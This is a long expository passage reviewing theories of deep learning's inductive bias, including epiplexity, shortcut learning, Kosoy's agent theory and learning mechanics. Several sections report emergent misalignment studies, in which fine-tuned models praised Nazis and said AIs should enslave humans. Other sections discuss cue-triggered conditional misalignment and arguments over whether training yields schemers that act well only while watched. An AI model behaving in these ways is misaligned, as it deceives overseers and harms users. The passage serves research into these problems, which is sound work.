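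The proof uses a universal mixture with access to p. This mixture includes p itself as a predictor, so its loss exceeds p's by at most a constant. Giving it access to q too raises its loss by at most a constant. The loss of p is therefore at least that of M_{p,q} minus a constant, and the loss of M_q minus that of M_{p,q} is I_q(p : x).

Suppose x records the results of a thousand future matches that nobody can predict better than a coin toss would. M_q loses about 1,000 bits. A program that happens to contain the results loses none, but it also contains about 1,000 bits of information about x. A program that contains an endless list of random digits is infinitely long, so the ordinary regret bound is useless against it. The new bound stays small because the digits carry almost no information about x.

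A companion theorem shows that nobody can reliably create such information. If a process writes a predictor using r bits of new instructions, the store q and random numbers, the chance that the predictor has more than r + 20 bits (plus a constant) of information about x is at most about one in a million. An engineer can therefore beat M_q substantially only by luck or by using information that was missing from q.

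This answers the language objection better than the invariance theorem does. If a person has a useful language, q contains it, and specifying it adds only the length of a pointer. In the 19-number example, a learner can easily choose the identity after one observation, but choosing the cubic before seeing all three would take information equivalent to the observations themselves.

However, the theorem does not guarantee that M_q will predict well. If the data look random to the learner, M_q predicts badly, and so does every realistic alternative. The theorem also does not account for computing time. Nobody can run M_q, and by Putnam's argument, any predictor that someone can run has unlimited regret against another that takes about as long to run.

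Applying the theorem to deep learning would require specifying q for an untrained network and showing that training approximates M_q. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that q might consist of common computing primitives, but if researchers choose q after seeing what the network learns, they could fit it to almost any bias. As evidence that training approximates M_q, they cite the simplicity of random networks, the large share of weight space that imitates narrow networks, and Jacot's link between weights and circuits, but they call this evidence preliminary. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether the bias extends to all short programs, or what this would mean for practical training.

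### Training networks on random programs

Special training data might produce universal prediction even if ordinary training does not. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya and colleagues generated training sequences by running random programs on universal computers, with a limit on running time. To predict the next symbol of such a sequence, a network has to infer from the early symbols what kind of program is running. With ideal training on unlimited data, its predictions would approach those of Solomonoff induction as the limits on the programs were relaxed. The researchers conclude that networks can learn universal prediction strategies this way.

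The experiment shows that a network can acquire something like this preference from data, but not that networks have it before training, which an account of their inductive bias needs to show. However, Ebtekar and colleagues note that the network's success on longer programs must come partly from a bias of its own. It has to generalise to nearly all of these programs without having seen them, because a particular 40-bit program turns up only about once in a trillion draws if each bit comes from a coin toss.

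The guarantee also applies to the ideal predictor, while a real network has limited size and imperfect training. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* studies how much of the guarantee still holds when a network only approximates that predictor, including when it learns from a finite number of sequences.

### Counting computation

Kolmogorov complexity takes no account of how long a program runs. The output of a good pseudorandom generator therefore counts as simple, although it looks like pure noise to any learner with realistic computing power and no access to the secret seed. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define a measure for learners with limited computation. Among all programs P that can run within a time T, take the one that minimises

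|P| + average of log₂(1/P(X)),

where |P| is the program's length in bits and P(X) is the probability it gives to the data X. The length of this best program is the *epiplexity* of the data, and the average loss that remains is the *time-bounded entropy*. Epiplexity measures the structure that a learner with time T can use, and time-bounded entropy measures what looks random to it.

Suppose a 1,000-bit program leaves 600,000 bits of loss on some dataset, and a 50,000-bit program leaves 500,000. The totals are 601,000 and 550,000. The longer program has the lower total, so the epiplexity is 50,000 bits. There may also be a 2,000-bit program that predicts everything perfectly but takes a thousand years to run. With enough time, that program would have the lowest total, and the epiplexity would fall to 2,000 bits.

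Finzi and colleagues prove that, for any polynomial-time learner, the output of a secure pseudorandom generator has nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. Proving that some data have high epiplexity is harder. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, they show only that epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length.

In practice, they estimate epiplexity by training networks. The simpler method adds up how far the loss at each step of training lies above the final loss. A network whose loss keeps falling for a long time has absorbed a lot, while one whose loss never falls, or falls at once, has absorbed little. A more rigorous method trains one network on data generated by another and counts the bits needed to describe that process. It typically gives estimates several times smaller, but the two methods rank datasets similarly.

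The clearest example from Finzi and colleagues uses *cellular automata*, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At each step, all the cells change at once according to a fixed rule, based on each cell's own value and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues gave language models a random starting row of 64 cells and trained them to predict the row 48 steps later.

| Rule | New value of a cell | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
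|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Low | Low |
| 30 | 1 if exactly one of these holds: the left neighbour is 1; the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | Highest possible | None |
| 54 | 1 if exactly one of these holds: the cell is 1; the left or right neighbour is 1 | Medium | High |

Kolmogorov complexity cannot explain why the networks learned nothing about the outcome of rule 30 but made steady progress on rule 54. The two rules differ only in that the cell and its left neighbour swap roles, so their programs have practically the same length.

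The order of the data also matters. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on records of chess games, putting either the moves or the final position first. Both orders have the same Kolmogorov complexity, apart from a constant. Putting the position first made the data harder to predict but also increased their epiplexity. The researchers suggest that the model then has to learn to understand the board better to work out which moves led to the position. The difference disappeared with little computing power.

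Epiplexity comes closer than program length to describing what a network can learn from data. But it measures only the amount of structure, not the kind, and Finzi and colleagues stress that a high value does not guarantee success on a particular task. The estimates are also made using networks, so they already reflect the networks' bias. It would therefore be circular to cite rule 54's high measured epiplexity as the reason networks learn it.

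The formal definition avoids this circularity, but it limits only how long a program takes to run, not how long it takes to find. Suppose each label is the product of 10 of the 100 input bits. A short, fast program can predict every label from the inputs, so under the definition the labels have low epiplexity and no remaining entropy. But a network trained by gradient descent would do no better than chance in any realistic training time. Finzi and colleagues' estimates take training time into account, so for this task they would be very different from the values they are meant to approximate.

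## What does the bias decide when the training data leave the answer open?

More data usually make a learner's bias matter less, because enough contrary examples can override a soft bias. But if two rules agree on every training example, more examples of the same kind can't distinguish between them. The bias alone then determines which rule a network follows on inputs where the two disagree.

### Two features that agree in training

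Suppose a linear model learns to tell cows from camels using two numbers, x₁ for the animal's shape and x₂ for the colour of the ground. In the training photographs, every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. Cows have the input (1, 3) and label +1, and camels have the input (−1, −3) and label −1. Any weights with w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 fit perfectly, and gradient descent from zero finds the smallest of them, (0.1, 0.3). A cow on sand has the input (1, −3), so the output is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and the model classifies it as a camel.

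Now suppose the programmer records colour on a scale six times smaller, so that cows have the input (1, 0.5). Gradient descent finds the weights (0.8, 0.4). A cow on sand scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the model classifies it as a cow.

Both models correctly classify every test photograph of a cow on grass or a camel on sand. The choice of units determined how they classify a cow on sand, and no ordinary test would have revealed this. Generalisation bounds wouldn't reveal it either, because they apply only to new examples from the same source as the training data. A change of source is called a *distribution shift*.

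Neural networks also have biases of this kind. In *The inductive bias of deep learning*, Ortiz Jimenez (2023) studied data that a network can separate with a straight boundary and found that, for most networks, the outcome depends on the direction in which the classes differ. Each architecture has its own ranking of directions, which one can find by drawing weights at random.

### Shortcuts and wrong goals

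A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in training but not in the situations the designers care about. In 2018 Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time, and ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network trained on ImageNet, chose it 22% of the time. Training the network on images repainted in random styles, which made texture useless for predicting the label, raised its share of shape answers to 81%. In 2023 a vision transformer with 22 billion weights reached 87%, so neural networks do not always prefer texture.

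In 2020 Shah and colleagues trained networks on images that each had a handwritten digit stacked on top of a photograph of a vehicle, with 0s always paired with cars and 1s with trucks. The networks relied on the digit alone. Swapping the vehicles at random made no difference to their accuracy, while swapping the digits reduced it to about 50%. In other experiments, networks used the simpler feature even when a more complex one was more reliable.

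Even the random starting weights can matter. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an ImageNet classifier that differed only in their random seeds. The copies had almost identical accuracy on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied far more on some kinds of altered image.

When the learner is an agent that acts to earn rewards, the same problem is called *goal misgeneralisation*. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it had to reach a coin that was always at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It could still play the game well, but it had learned to go right rather than get the coin.

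### Insecure code and harmful answers

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no comment or explanation. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. But when asked harmless questions unrelated to code, it also gave illegal advice, praised Nazi ideology and asserted that AIs should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, another model judged 20% of its answers to be misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. For a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

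The training data fit at least two rules: write insecure code when asked for code, or be harmful in general. The data contain no examples of users who are bored or want to make money quickly, so the model's bias determines how it answers them.

In control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not make the model broadly misaligned, and neither did fine-tuning it to comply with harmful requests. The most informative control used the same insecure code but had the user ask for it, for example to use in teaching. That model learned to produce the same outputs but did not become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the assistant's apparent intent matters, as well as the content of its answers.

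The effect also occurs with data other than code. The researchers instructed a model to be evil and had it continue number sequences. They then removed the instruction from the data and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the sequences, which included many numbers with bad associations, such as 666. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers, mostly when the test questions were formatted like the training data. The effect also occurred in a base model, which had no training as an assistant, so safety training can't be the sole cause.

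Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models with two random seeds each. They compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with models fine-tuned on secure code, to rule out damage that any fine-tuning might do. The insecure-code versions were significantly more misaligned with both seeds for only two models, both with over 200 billion weights, and with one seed for three others. They also point out that on Betley and colleagues' 48 questions chosen in advance, GPT-4o's rate was 6%, not 20%.

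In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and dangerous advice. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result, the models' average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to size. The two newest models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B (0.079), changed least, but this may not mean that newer models have a safer bias. The fine-tuning method left part of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual architecture untouched, and Gemma-4-31B still became much more deceptive.

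### Why the broad rule wins

For most language-model behaviour, researchers see only the solution that training produced. Emergent misalignment is a rare case in which they have compared that solution with an alternative. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues showed in 2026 that the general solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability. This is about as close as anyone has come to measuring an inductive bias directly in a language model.

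The bias towards becoming harmful in general, rather than only in code, may be related to biases known from simpler models, where gradient descent tends towards small weights and away from regions where the loss curves sharply. Those biases would favour general harmfulness if it takes a smaller change to the weights than harmfulness only in code and is less sensitive to disturbance. But the theorems about them don't cover the fine-tuning of language models.

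Zhang and colleagues looked for the narrow solution by fine-tuning one model on risky financial advice while varying how the step size rose and fell during training. They wanted a run that fitted the data at least as well as another but behaved better elsewhere. The differences they found were small and shrank as they sampled more answers. This supports the view that the narrow solution is hard to reach, although they tested only one model and dataset this way, and all the runs may have ended in the same region.

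In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the reason inside the network. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of them active at a time. They built it using text from GPT-4o's pre-training, the long first stage of training on general text. Of 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad advice. They added each one to the original model's activity and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

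Wang and colleagues also produced general misalignment with reinforcement learning, in which a grader only scores the model's own answers. A score carries much less information than a written example, so they conclude that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found related features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They searched a million web documents for text that activates these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

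On this account, much of the bias comes from the text the model read before fine-tuning. Strengthening an existing feature for villainous characters is enough to fit all the insecure code, while the narrow rule also requires the model to switch that feature off outside code. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues used a model's internal response to each question before fine-tuning to predict 20–50% of the variation in how well it would answer afterwards. But even if the feature comes from pre-training, that does not explain why gradient descent strengthens an existing general feature instead of building a narrow one.

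Other researchers explain the effect by the intent the data imply, or by properties of the training process. Domingues and colleagues note that each account rests on different models and data, so nobody can yet test them against each other. Superficial features of the data also affect the results. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a misaligned model on safe financial advice, and it seemed to recover after only 40 examples. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared when the researchers made the lengths similar.

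Researchers also disagree about when the misalignment appears. In the open models where Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect, the model had learned on average 93% of the coding task before misalignment became significant. In five of seven runs, stopping early avoided significant misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the skill. This might suggest that training finds the narrow rule first. However, Betley and colleagues tracked the probability of misaligned answers in another model and saw it rise steadily from about the 40th step, while performance on the coding task was still improving. They doubted that early stopping would be enough. Misalignment could be growing gradually well before it produces enough bad answers to count as significant.

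Adding data about the right behaviour outside code can still leave open whether that behaviour should depend on context. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested three remedies: mixing in harmless data, fine-tuning afterwards on examples of good behaviour, and *inoculation prompting*, which adds an instruction to the training examples that accounts for the bad behaviour. Each appeared to work in standard tests, but when certain contextual cues were present, the models were as broadly misaligned as untreated ones. Good answers in ordinary contexts fit both "always behave well" and "behave well unless the cue is present", and the models had learned something closer to the second.

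### Would training produce a model that only pretends?

Betley and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as diffuse and not directed at a goal. A more worrying possibility is *scheming*, in which a model has aims its developers did not intend and behaves well during training only because doing so helps it pursue those aims later. A sincere model and a successful schemer would give the same answers in training, so the data could not distinguish them.

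In the 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a *counting argument* for expecting schemers. A sincere model needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since nearly all of them would give it a reason to cooperate for now. Among the possible models that do well in training, there are therefore "more" schemers than sincere models, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith finds a looser version more convincing. If there are many ways to end up with a schemer, the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it.

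*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a 2026 forum post, gives the general form of a counting argument. If we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, we will probably get an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. An inductive bias could be such a reason.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody that applies the same reasoning to a network trained on 992 examples of four-digit addition. By the no-free-lunch count, nearly all the functions that fit these examples are wrong almost everywhere else, so the network should fail on new problems. Yet networks do learn to generalise on this task. Researchers have found bad solutions very close in weight space to a good one, so the explanation is not that bad solutions are out of reach.

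The parody is a good objection to counting functions as if each were equally likely. But in the discussion below the essay, Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, and others argue for counting weight settings or programs instead. Simple functions correspond to more of these, so the revised count predicts that networks will generalise. Hubinger and the others claim that it still favours schemers.

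The revised argument depends on two quantities:

odds of a schemer = (number of scheming solutions × average probability of each) / (number of sincere solutions × average probability of each).

Suppose there are a million scheming solutions for every sincere one, but each needs k extra bits of description, for instance to work out when to pretend, and each extra bit halves its probability. The odds of getting a schemer rather than a sincere model are then 10⁶/2ᵏ. With k = 10, a schemer is about 1,000 times as likely as a sincere model, and with k = 30, about 1,000 times less likely. Nobody knows k for a large network, or whether an extra bit really halves the probability. Complex solutions can be numerous enough to outweigh even a strong bias toward each simple one. The tanh networks of Mingard and colleagues strongly favoured each individual simple function but still usually computed complex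 ones.

According to the *simplicity argument*, scheming solutions may be simpler than sincere ones. A schemer can have any goal, so training could settle on a very simple one, while a sincere model needs the specific, complicated goals its developers intended. Belrose and Pope object that "simple" is ambiguous here, as it was for Solomonoff induction, so we can't use intuitions about which goals are simple to judge which are likely.

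They also argue that networks' known biases make scheming less likely. Networks favour functions that change slowly with their inputs, but a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply at a subtle sign that it was no longer supervised. This argument is relevant but not strong, because the conditionally misaligned models also changed their behaviour sharply in response to cues, though nobody had trained them to. A preference for low frequencies in pixels or bits also may not extend to functions of the concepts a language model has already learned.

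Belrose and Pope also deny that a network is likely to contain a separate "slot" that could hold any goal. In their view, a network learns many habits that depend on context, and a goal is a way of describing the resulting behaviour. If so, we can't infer the number of solutions from the number of conceivable goals. But the original problem remains, because habits also have to extend somehow to situations outside the training data, and Belrose and Pope accept that nobody yet knows which habits will dominate there.

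### What each side would need to show

The addition network does well on new problems of the same kind, but by assumption a schemer would too, so ordinary generalisation is weak evidence here. The relevant evidence comes from cases that training left open, and it is mixed. Networks have followed texture, a stacked digit and the right-hand edge of the screen instead of the intended cue, but they can also be easy to correct. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay points out that placing the coin at random in only a couple of percent of CoinRun's training levels was enough to fix the agent. The agent learned the intended rule even though countless strange rules would also have fitted those levels.

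That remedy works because moving the coin makes the two rules earn different rewards. Another commenter replies that a capable schemer would give the right answers in training whatever its goal was, so almost any goal is compatible with the training data. Extra examples could expose it only if it failed to recognise a test. The same commenter grants that deception takes more computation than honesty, because the model has to keep track of both the truth and its story. If training favours models that use less computation, this makes schemers less likely, but nobody knows by how much.

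To justify expecting scheming, someone would have to show that the bias of real training makes schemers more likely than not in networks capable of sustained deception. Listing possible goals doesn't show this. Dismissing scheming requires evidence that the bias favours sincere models even when schemers earn the same reward. Belrose and Pope put the chance of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less, but a flaw in an argument for scheming isn't enough to support so low a number. Both positions need a comparison, still missing, of how easily training reaches schemers and sincere models, like the one Soligo and colleagues made for narrow and general misalignment.

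## How could a theory of deep learning be joined to learning theory?

Many theorems in learning theory guarantee that a certain method will find the truth from a certain amount of data, provided the truth lies in a certain class of hypotheses. To apply them to neural networks, someone would first have to describe the class that networks learn. Vanessa Kosoy hopes to put such a description into a general theory of agents. Simon and colleagues are working towards a physics-like theory of training, which they call *learning mechanics*. They aim to predict what networks typically do, whereas Kosoy wants guarantees.

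### What a specification would contain

A full specification of what deep learning assumes would have four parts:

1. a class of data sources, described without mentioning networks or training;
2. a proof or well-tested prediction that trained networks succeed on these sources with a feasible amount of data and computing time;
3. a way to measure whether a real dataset belongs to the class;
4. correct predictions of failure outside the class.

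The description has to cover the labels as well as the inputs, because networks can learn the same photographs easily with one labelling and not at all with another. Ideally it would contain a few adjustable numbers that take different values for photographs, text and proteins. The random hierarchy model has this form, since its data sources differ mainly in their numbers of classes, symbols, synonyms and levels.

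A theorem would meet the second requirement if it showed that, for a network and optimiser in practical use, the number of examples and training steps needed grows at most polynomially with input size. A formula that had correctly predicted the results of many new experiments would also meet it. Cagnetta and colleagues' formula for the random hierarchy model, n_c × mᴸ, is of this kind, and is supported by a rough derivation and experiments on artificial data.

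The measurement has to come from the data, not from training a network and looking at its test score, because the class is supposed to explain that score. No real dataset will fit a simple definition exactly, so the theorem or formula also has to allow for small departures from the class.

If the theory doesn't predict where networks fail, its class could be much too narrow. Proving that networks learn every straight line, and finding a real dataset that is nearly straight, would not show that deep learning assumes straightness, because networks also learn many curves. The most informative result would be two sources that differ in one property, with networks succeeding on one and failing on the other. Cagnetta and colleagues found two such sources when they kept their hierarchy but made every pair of symbols equally common under every class label.

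Kernel regression, the solved case, has all four parts. The random hierarchy model still lacks the third for photographs.

### Kosoy's theory of agents

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) describes Kosoy's research programme on agents, by which she means systems that build sophisticated models of the world and use them to make and carry out plans. The programme starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which no computer can run. AIXI assumes that its environment was drawn from Solomonoff's prior over programs, and it always takes the action with the highest expected reward.

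Kosoy takes from statistical learning theory the demand for a *frequentist guarantee*, meaning that the learner approaches the best possible performance in every environment in its class. AIXI does well on average over the environments in its prior, but we live in only one universe, and a good average does not show that AIXI would do well in ours. She sees a hint that such guarantees exist in the fact that people can write code and design rockets, even though evolution selected them for gathering berries and escaping lions.

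She takes the requirement that learning be feasible from computational learning theory. Here the standard model of an environment is a *Markov decision process*, a list of states in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. The number of such processes grows exponentially with the number of states, but efficient algorithms can learn any of them if no move is irreversible.

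In her interview with Petillo, Kosoy says she studies agents in general because the algorithms that eventually produce human-level AI may not be today's. She also wants the theory to cover humans, so that it can describe how a machine might learn a person's values. She does not focus on deep learning because it lacks the mathematical account her theorems would need. The written agenda adds that academic researchers already give the subject plenty of attention, and that a breakthrough might make AI systems more capable before anyone knows how to make them safe.

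Her theory most needs what she calls a *frugal universal prior* to replace Solomonoff's prior. It should favour hypotheses with short descriptions and be rich enough to describe the real world. An agent should also be able, in a feasible time, to find a nearly optimal plan for each hypothesis and to learn which hypothesis is right.

Kosoy expects such a prior to rely on the world being made of parts. Suppose an environment contains 20 objects, each with 10 possible states. Together they have 10²⁰ states, far too many to learn one at a time. If the objects do not affect each other, an agent can learn each one separately, for a total of only 200 states. One of her candidate languages for hypotheses can combine separate parts and processes on different time scales. The time needed to compute the best plan then grows only polynomially with the length of the description.

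*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls it plausible that transformers and similar networks already learn according to a frugal prior. If so, a theory of their inductive bias would also be a theory of the prior. Parity supports this idea, because both the networks and the prior would have to treat it as complex. Researchers believe that no fast method can learn large parities from examples with some wrong labels, so a prior that gave noisy parities short descriptions would not be frugal. But a frugal prior must also make planning feasible, and the networks' success at predicting labels or words is not evidence that their prior does so.

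### Where the missing class would go

Joining the two theories would mean putting a description of what networks learn into theorems that currently leave the hypothesis class open. Kosoy told Petillo that strong conjectures about deep learning could be enough in place of a full proof, much as cryptographers rely on unproven but well-tested assumptions.

Theorists could use the class most directly in regret bounds. An agent's *regret* is how much less reward it earns than an agent that knew the environment from the start. For *bandit* problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown payoffs, Russo and Van Roy proved a bound on regret that grows with the square root of the prior's entropy, which measures how much the agent has to learn. A prior with a quarter of the entropy would halve this bound. If theorists could state the prior that a network in effect uses, they could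 calculate that prior's entropy.

The true environment will probably not be in the class exactly. Another type of theorem allows for this, with a bound of the form

regret after T steps ≤ a term that grows more slowly than T + c × T × (distance from the environment to the class).

If the last term is 0.01 per step, the agent loses at most about 10,000 units of reward over a million steps, plus the slower-growing term. Zanette and colleagues proved a result of this kind for a class that contains estimates of the future reward from each action instead of descriptions of environments. For a network, the distance would show how much an imperfect description of its class matters.

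Kosoy's own approach to environments outside the class is *infra-Bayesianism*. A hypothesis in this theory can describe some features of the environment and leave the rest open, and the agent plans for the worst case the hypothesis allows. This may suit deep learning well, because a theory of natural data is likely to describe only some properties of images or text.

The class could also be used to define intelligence and agency. Legg and Hutter define a policy's intelligence as, essentially, its expected reward under Solomonoff's prior. A reply in the discussion of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes basing a realistic measure of agency on the frugal universal prior instead.

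### Assumptions that do not carry over

Most results about what networks learn assume that examples are drawn independently from a fixed source. An agent's examples break this assumption because its actions affect what it sees next. Suppose a network's model of the world is right on 99% of steps, and every error takes the agent into situations unlike its training data. Then only 37% of 100-step plans will avoid such situations. Kosoy has a similar worry about language models. She thinks protecting people from dangerous AI will require systems that plan better than humans, and that such plans lie far outside the human text these models learn to imitate.

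Some environments also contain *traps*, or moves that an agent cannot undo. For example, two environments may look the same at the start, but in one, action A permanently leads to high reward and action B to low reward, while in the other the effects are reversed. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in may choose the wrong action, and no later data can repair the mistake, so no regret bound can hold for a class that contains both environments. Even finding the plan with the best average result is NP-hard when traps are allowed, including when there are only a few simple hypotheses.

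An environment can have no traps and a short description and still be very hard to learn by acting in it. Suppose an agent gets a reward only after typing a secret 30-bit password, and can start again after each mistake. The environment's description is little longer than the password, and 30 keystrokes are enough to earn the reward. But there are about a billion possible passwords, so the agent needs about 537 million attempts on average. A network trained on records of successful logins would have the password in its data. So even if theorists proved that networks easily learn a class of environments from examples, an agent might be unable to learn the same class by exploring.

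*The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*, a blog post, argues that researchers use statistical terms for deep learning although the process differs radically from what those terms originally described. This is a more general objection to a merger, because if it is right, a hypothesis class may be the wrong kind of object to look for. The objection is weaker against Kosoy's project than against classical statistics, because her theorems could use any accurate description of how performance depends on the environment.

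If no one develops a theory of deep learning, Kosoy sees two other uses for her work. It might lead to new algorithms with guarantees. Or engineers might design networks by analogy with simpler algorithms that theorists understand, as they did when they based deep Q-learning, a method for training agents, on the older Q-learning.

### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues start from the training process. In training, gradients move weights through the space of possible settings, much as forces move objects through space in mechanics. Researchers can record every weight and gradient, but the process is still hard to understand because it is complex. They give five lines of evidence that a theory of deep learning is emerging.

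| Line of evidence | Example |
|---|---|
| Some simplified models have exact solutions | Deep linear networks; kernel regression |
| Very large networks are simpler to describe | Networks of infinite width are either lazy or rich |
| Simple laws describe overall measurements | Loss falls as a power law with more data |
| Researchers can separate the effects of different training settings | Rules for adjusting the step size as networks get wider |
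| Different systems behave alike | Convolutional networks and transformers can generate nearly identical images from the same noise |

The rules for the step size have had the clearest practical use. Theorists write the step size as η = η₀ × widthᶜ and find the exponent c that keeps the internal features changing at a steady rate as the network gets wider. With the right exponent, the best η₀ stays nearly the same, so engineers can tune it on a small, cheap network and use it for a large one. Simon told Imbue, an AI company that supports his research, that developers used this method a lot around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

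Much of this work is based on a belief that the paper calls the *discretization hypothesis*, which is that a practical network is a rough approximation to an ideal network of infinite size, much as a weather model approximates the atmosphere with a grid. Making the network larger would then improve its results by reducing the approximation error. The hypothesis could turn out to be false, for instance if someone found a general benefit of finite size that can't be obtained in any other way. If it is true, theorists could describe the bias of the infinite network and treat real networks as approximations to it.

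Two of the paper's ten open directions closely match missing parts of a specification. The first is a theory of natural data. Simon and colleagues suspect that models learn mostly from a small set of statistics, and they ask what these are and whether they differ between models or stages of training. An answer would help define the class and test whether a dataset belongs to it. The second is to find out whether training minimises some precise measure of a function's complexity, such as circuit size or weight norm, and when it does so exactly. This would describe the networks' preference. The two results would still have to fit together, because a preference for small circuits explains success on photographs only if small circuits can label photographs.

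### Typical behaviour or guarantees

Simon and colleagues prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to rigorous bounds on the worst case. This makes sense for explaining why networks work, because a worst-case bound has to cover even sources that nobody will ever encounter. They also expect their theory to fail in many small or specially constructed cases, and accept this in exchange for a simple theory of realistic ones.

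For Kosoy's purposes, that may be too much to give up. If 990 of 1,000 training runs make no errors and the other 10 fail completely, the average error is 1%, the same as if every run had an error of 1%. The average may be enough for a company choosing between two network designs, but someone who wants to rule out a dangerous model needs to know about the 10 runs. The constructed cases matter too, because an opponent may create them on purpose.

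A prediction of the average error implies a weak guarantee. If the average error over runs is 1%, at most a tenth of the runs can have an error of 10% or more, since otherwise the average would be higher. Predicting the spread of results as well would give a stronger guarantee. But either guarantee is only as reliable as the prediction, and applies only to data like those on which the prediction was tested.

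Predictions of typical behaviour could still be useful for safety, because some safety questions don't require a worst-case theorem. The Alignment Project of UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, includes two such questions among its research problems: which optimisers and architectures most strongly bias a model towards being helpful, and whether a model of training could predict how sensitive the weights are to particular training data.

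Simon told Imbue that he does not expect an end-to-end theory of deep learning, like the older one based on generalisation bounds, for some time. He hopes researchers will link the areas they already understand into something like a comprehensive theory within about a decade.

### Reasons for doubt

The most obvious objection is that good researchers have worked on a theory of deep learning for decades without producing one. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning's practical success is recent and has given theorists many new phenomena to explain, that the field is much larger than before, and that major sciences have usually taken several decades to develop. The point about new phenomena is the most convincing, because the goal has also changed. According to *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, an essay on the random-label experiment, deep learning theory in 2016 meant deriving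 generalisation bounds from statistical learning theory. The failure of that project is only limited evidence against a theory of training. Wilson thinks that existing frameworks already explain generalisation.

*Quick Paper Review*, a response on LessWrong, argues that the paper makes a better case that some theory exists than that the theory is broad or useful. The reviewer argues that learning mechanics has mostly explained effects that people already knew about. The reviewer grants that the scaling rules for training settings are an exception, but says toy models or experiments could have produced them. The reviewer adds that deep learning engineers report little use for the academic theory in language models. Those reports conflict with Simon's account of how widely developers used the rules, although engineers may use a rule without using the theory behind it.

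The reviewer also points out that learning mechanics isn't meant to identify the algorithm that any particular network has learned, so it could not be used to audit one. The paper leaves that to *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of the mechanisms inside trained networks. It compares mechanistic interpretability to biology and learning mechanics to physics. This limitation matters less for the question of what deep learning assumes, because an assumption shared by many networks would not depend on the algorithm inside one of them.

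### Is a theory of data enough?

Some critics think theorists should study data instead. In the discussion of *Quick Paper Review*, one commenter argues that the theory of networks is now sophisticated but still explains little about the best language models, which suggests that the important complexity is in the data. Writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but we have no principled way to work this out from the loss functions for the three tasks alone. A theory of data should be able to do this, and it might then predict what a model learns about one task from training on another.

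The reviewer replies that the no-free-lunch theorem applies to learners as much as to data. A rock does not generalise, however well structured its training data. The reviewer also asks why a theory of data should be more useful than the theory of networks has been, and why an adequate explanation must exist at all.

The first part of this reply is right. Image generators are a more realistic example, since the ideal denoiser and a trained network produce different pictures from the same training images. A theory of data could define the class and provide the measurement, but it could not show that networks succeed on that class. Simon and colleagues therefore say that both theories are necessary and treat them as parts of one project.

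The two may also be hard to develop separately. *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap*, another forum essay, argues that one cannot separate what is special about neural networks from what is special about real-world functions. Networks suit smooth functions and, if the networks are deep, functions that break down into a sequence of subtasks. The essay says classical learning theory is too general and recommends studying narrower, natural kinds of target. This is sensible advice for finding a candidate class, but testing the candidate still requires two separate measurements, one on networks trained on invented data and one on real data. Otherwise, a successful prediction would not show whether both halves of the explanation were true.

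### Will AI systems get there first?

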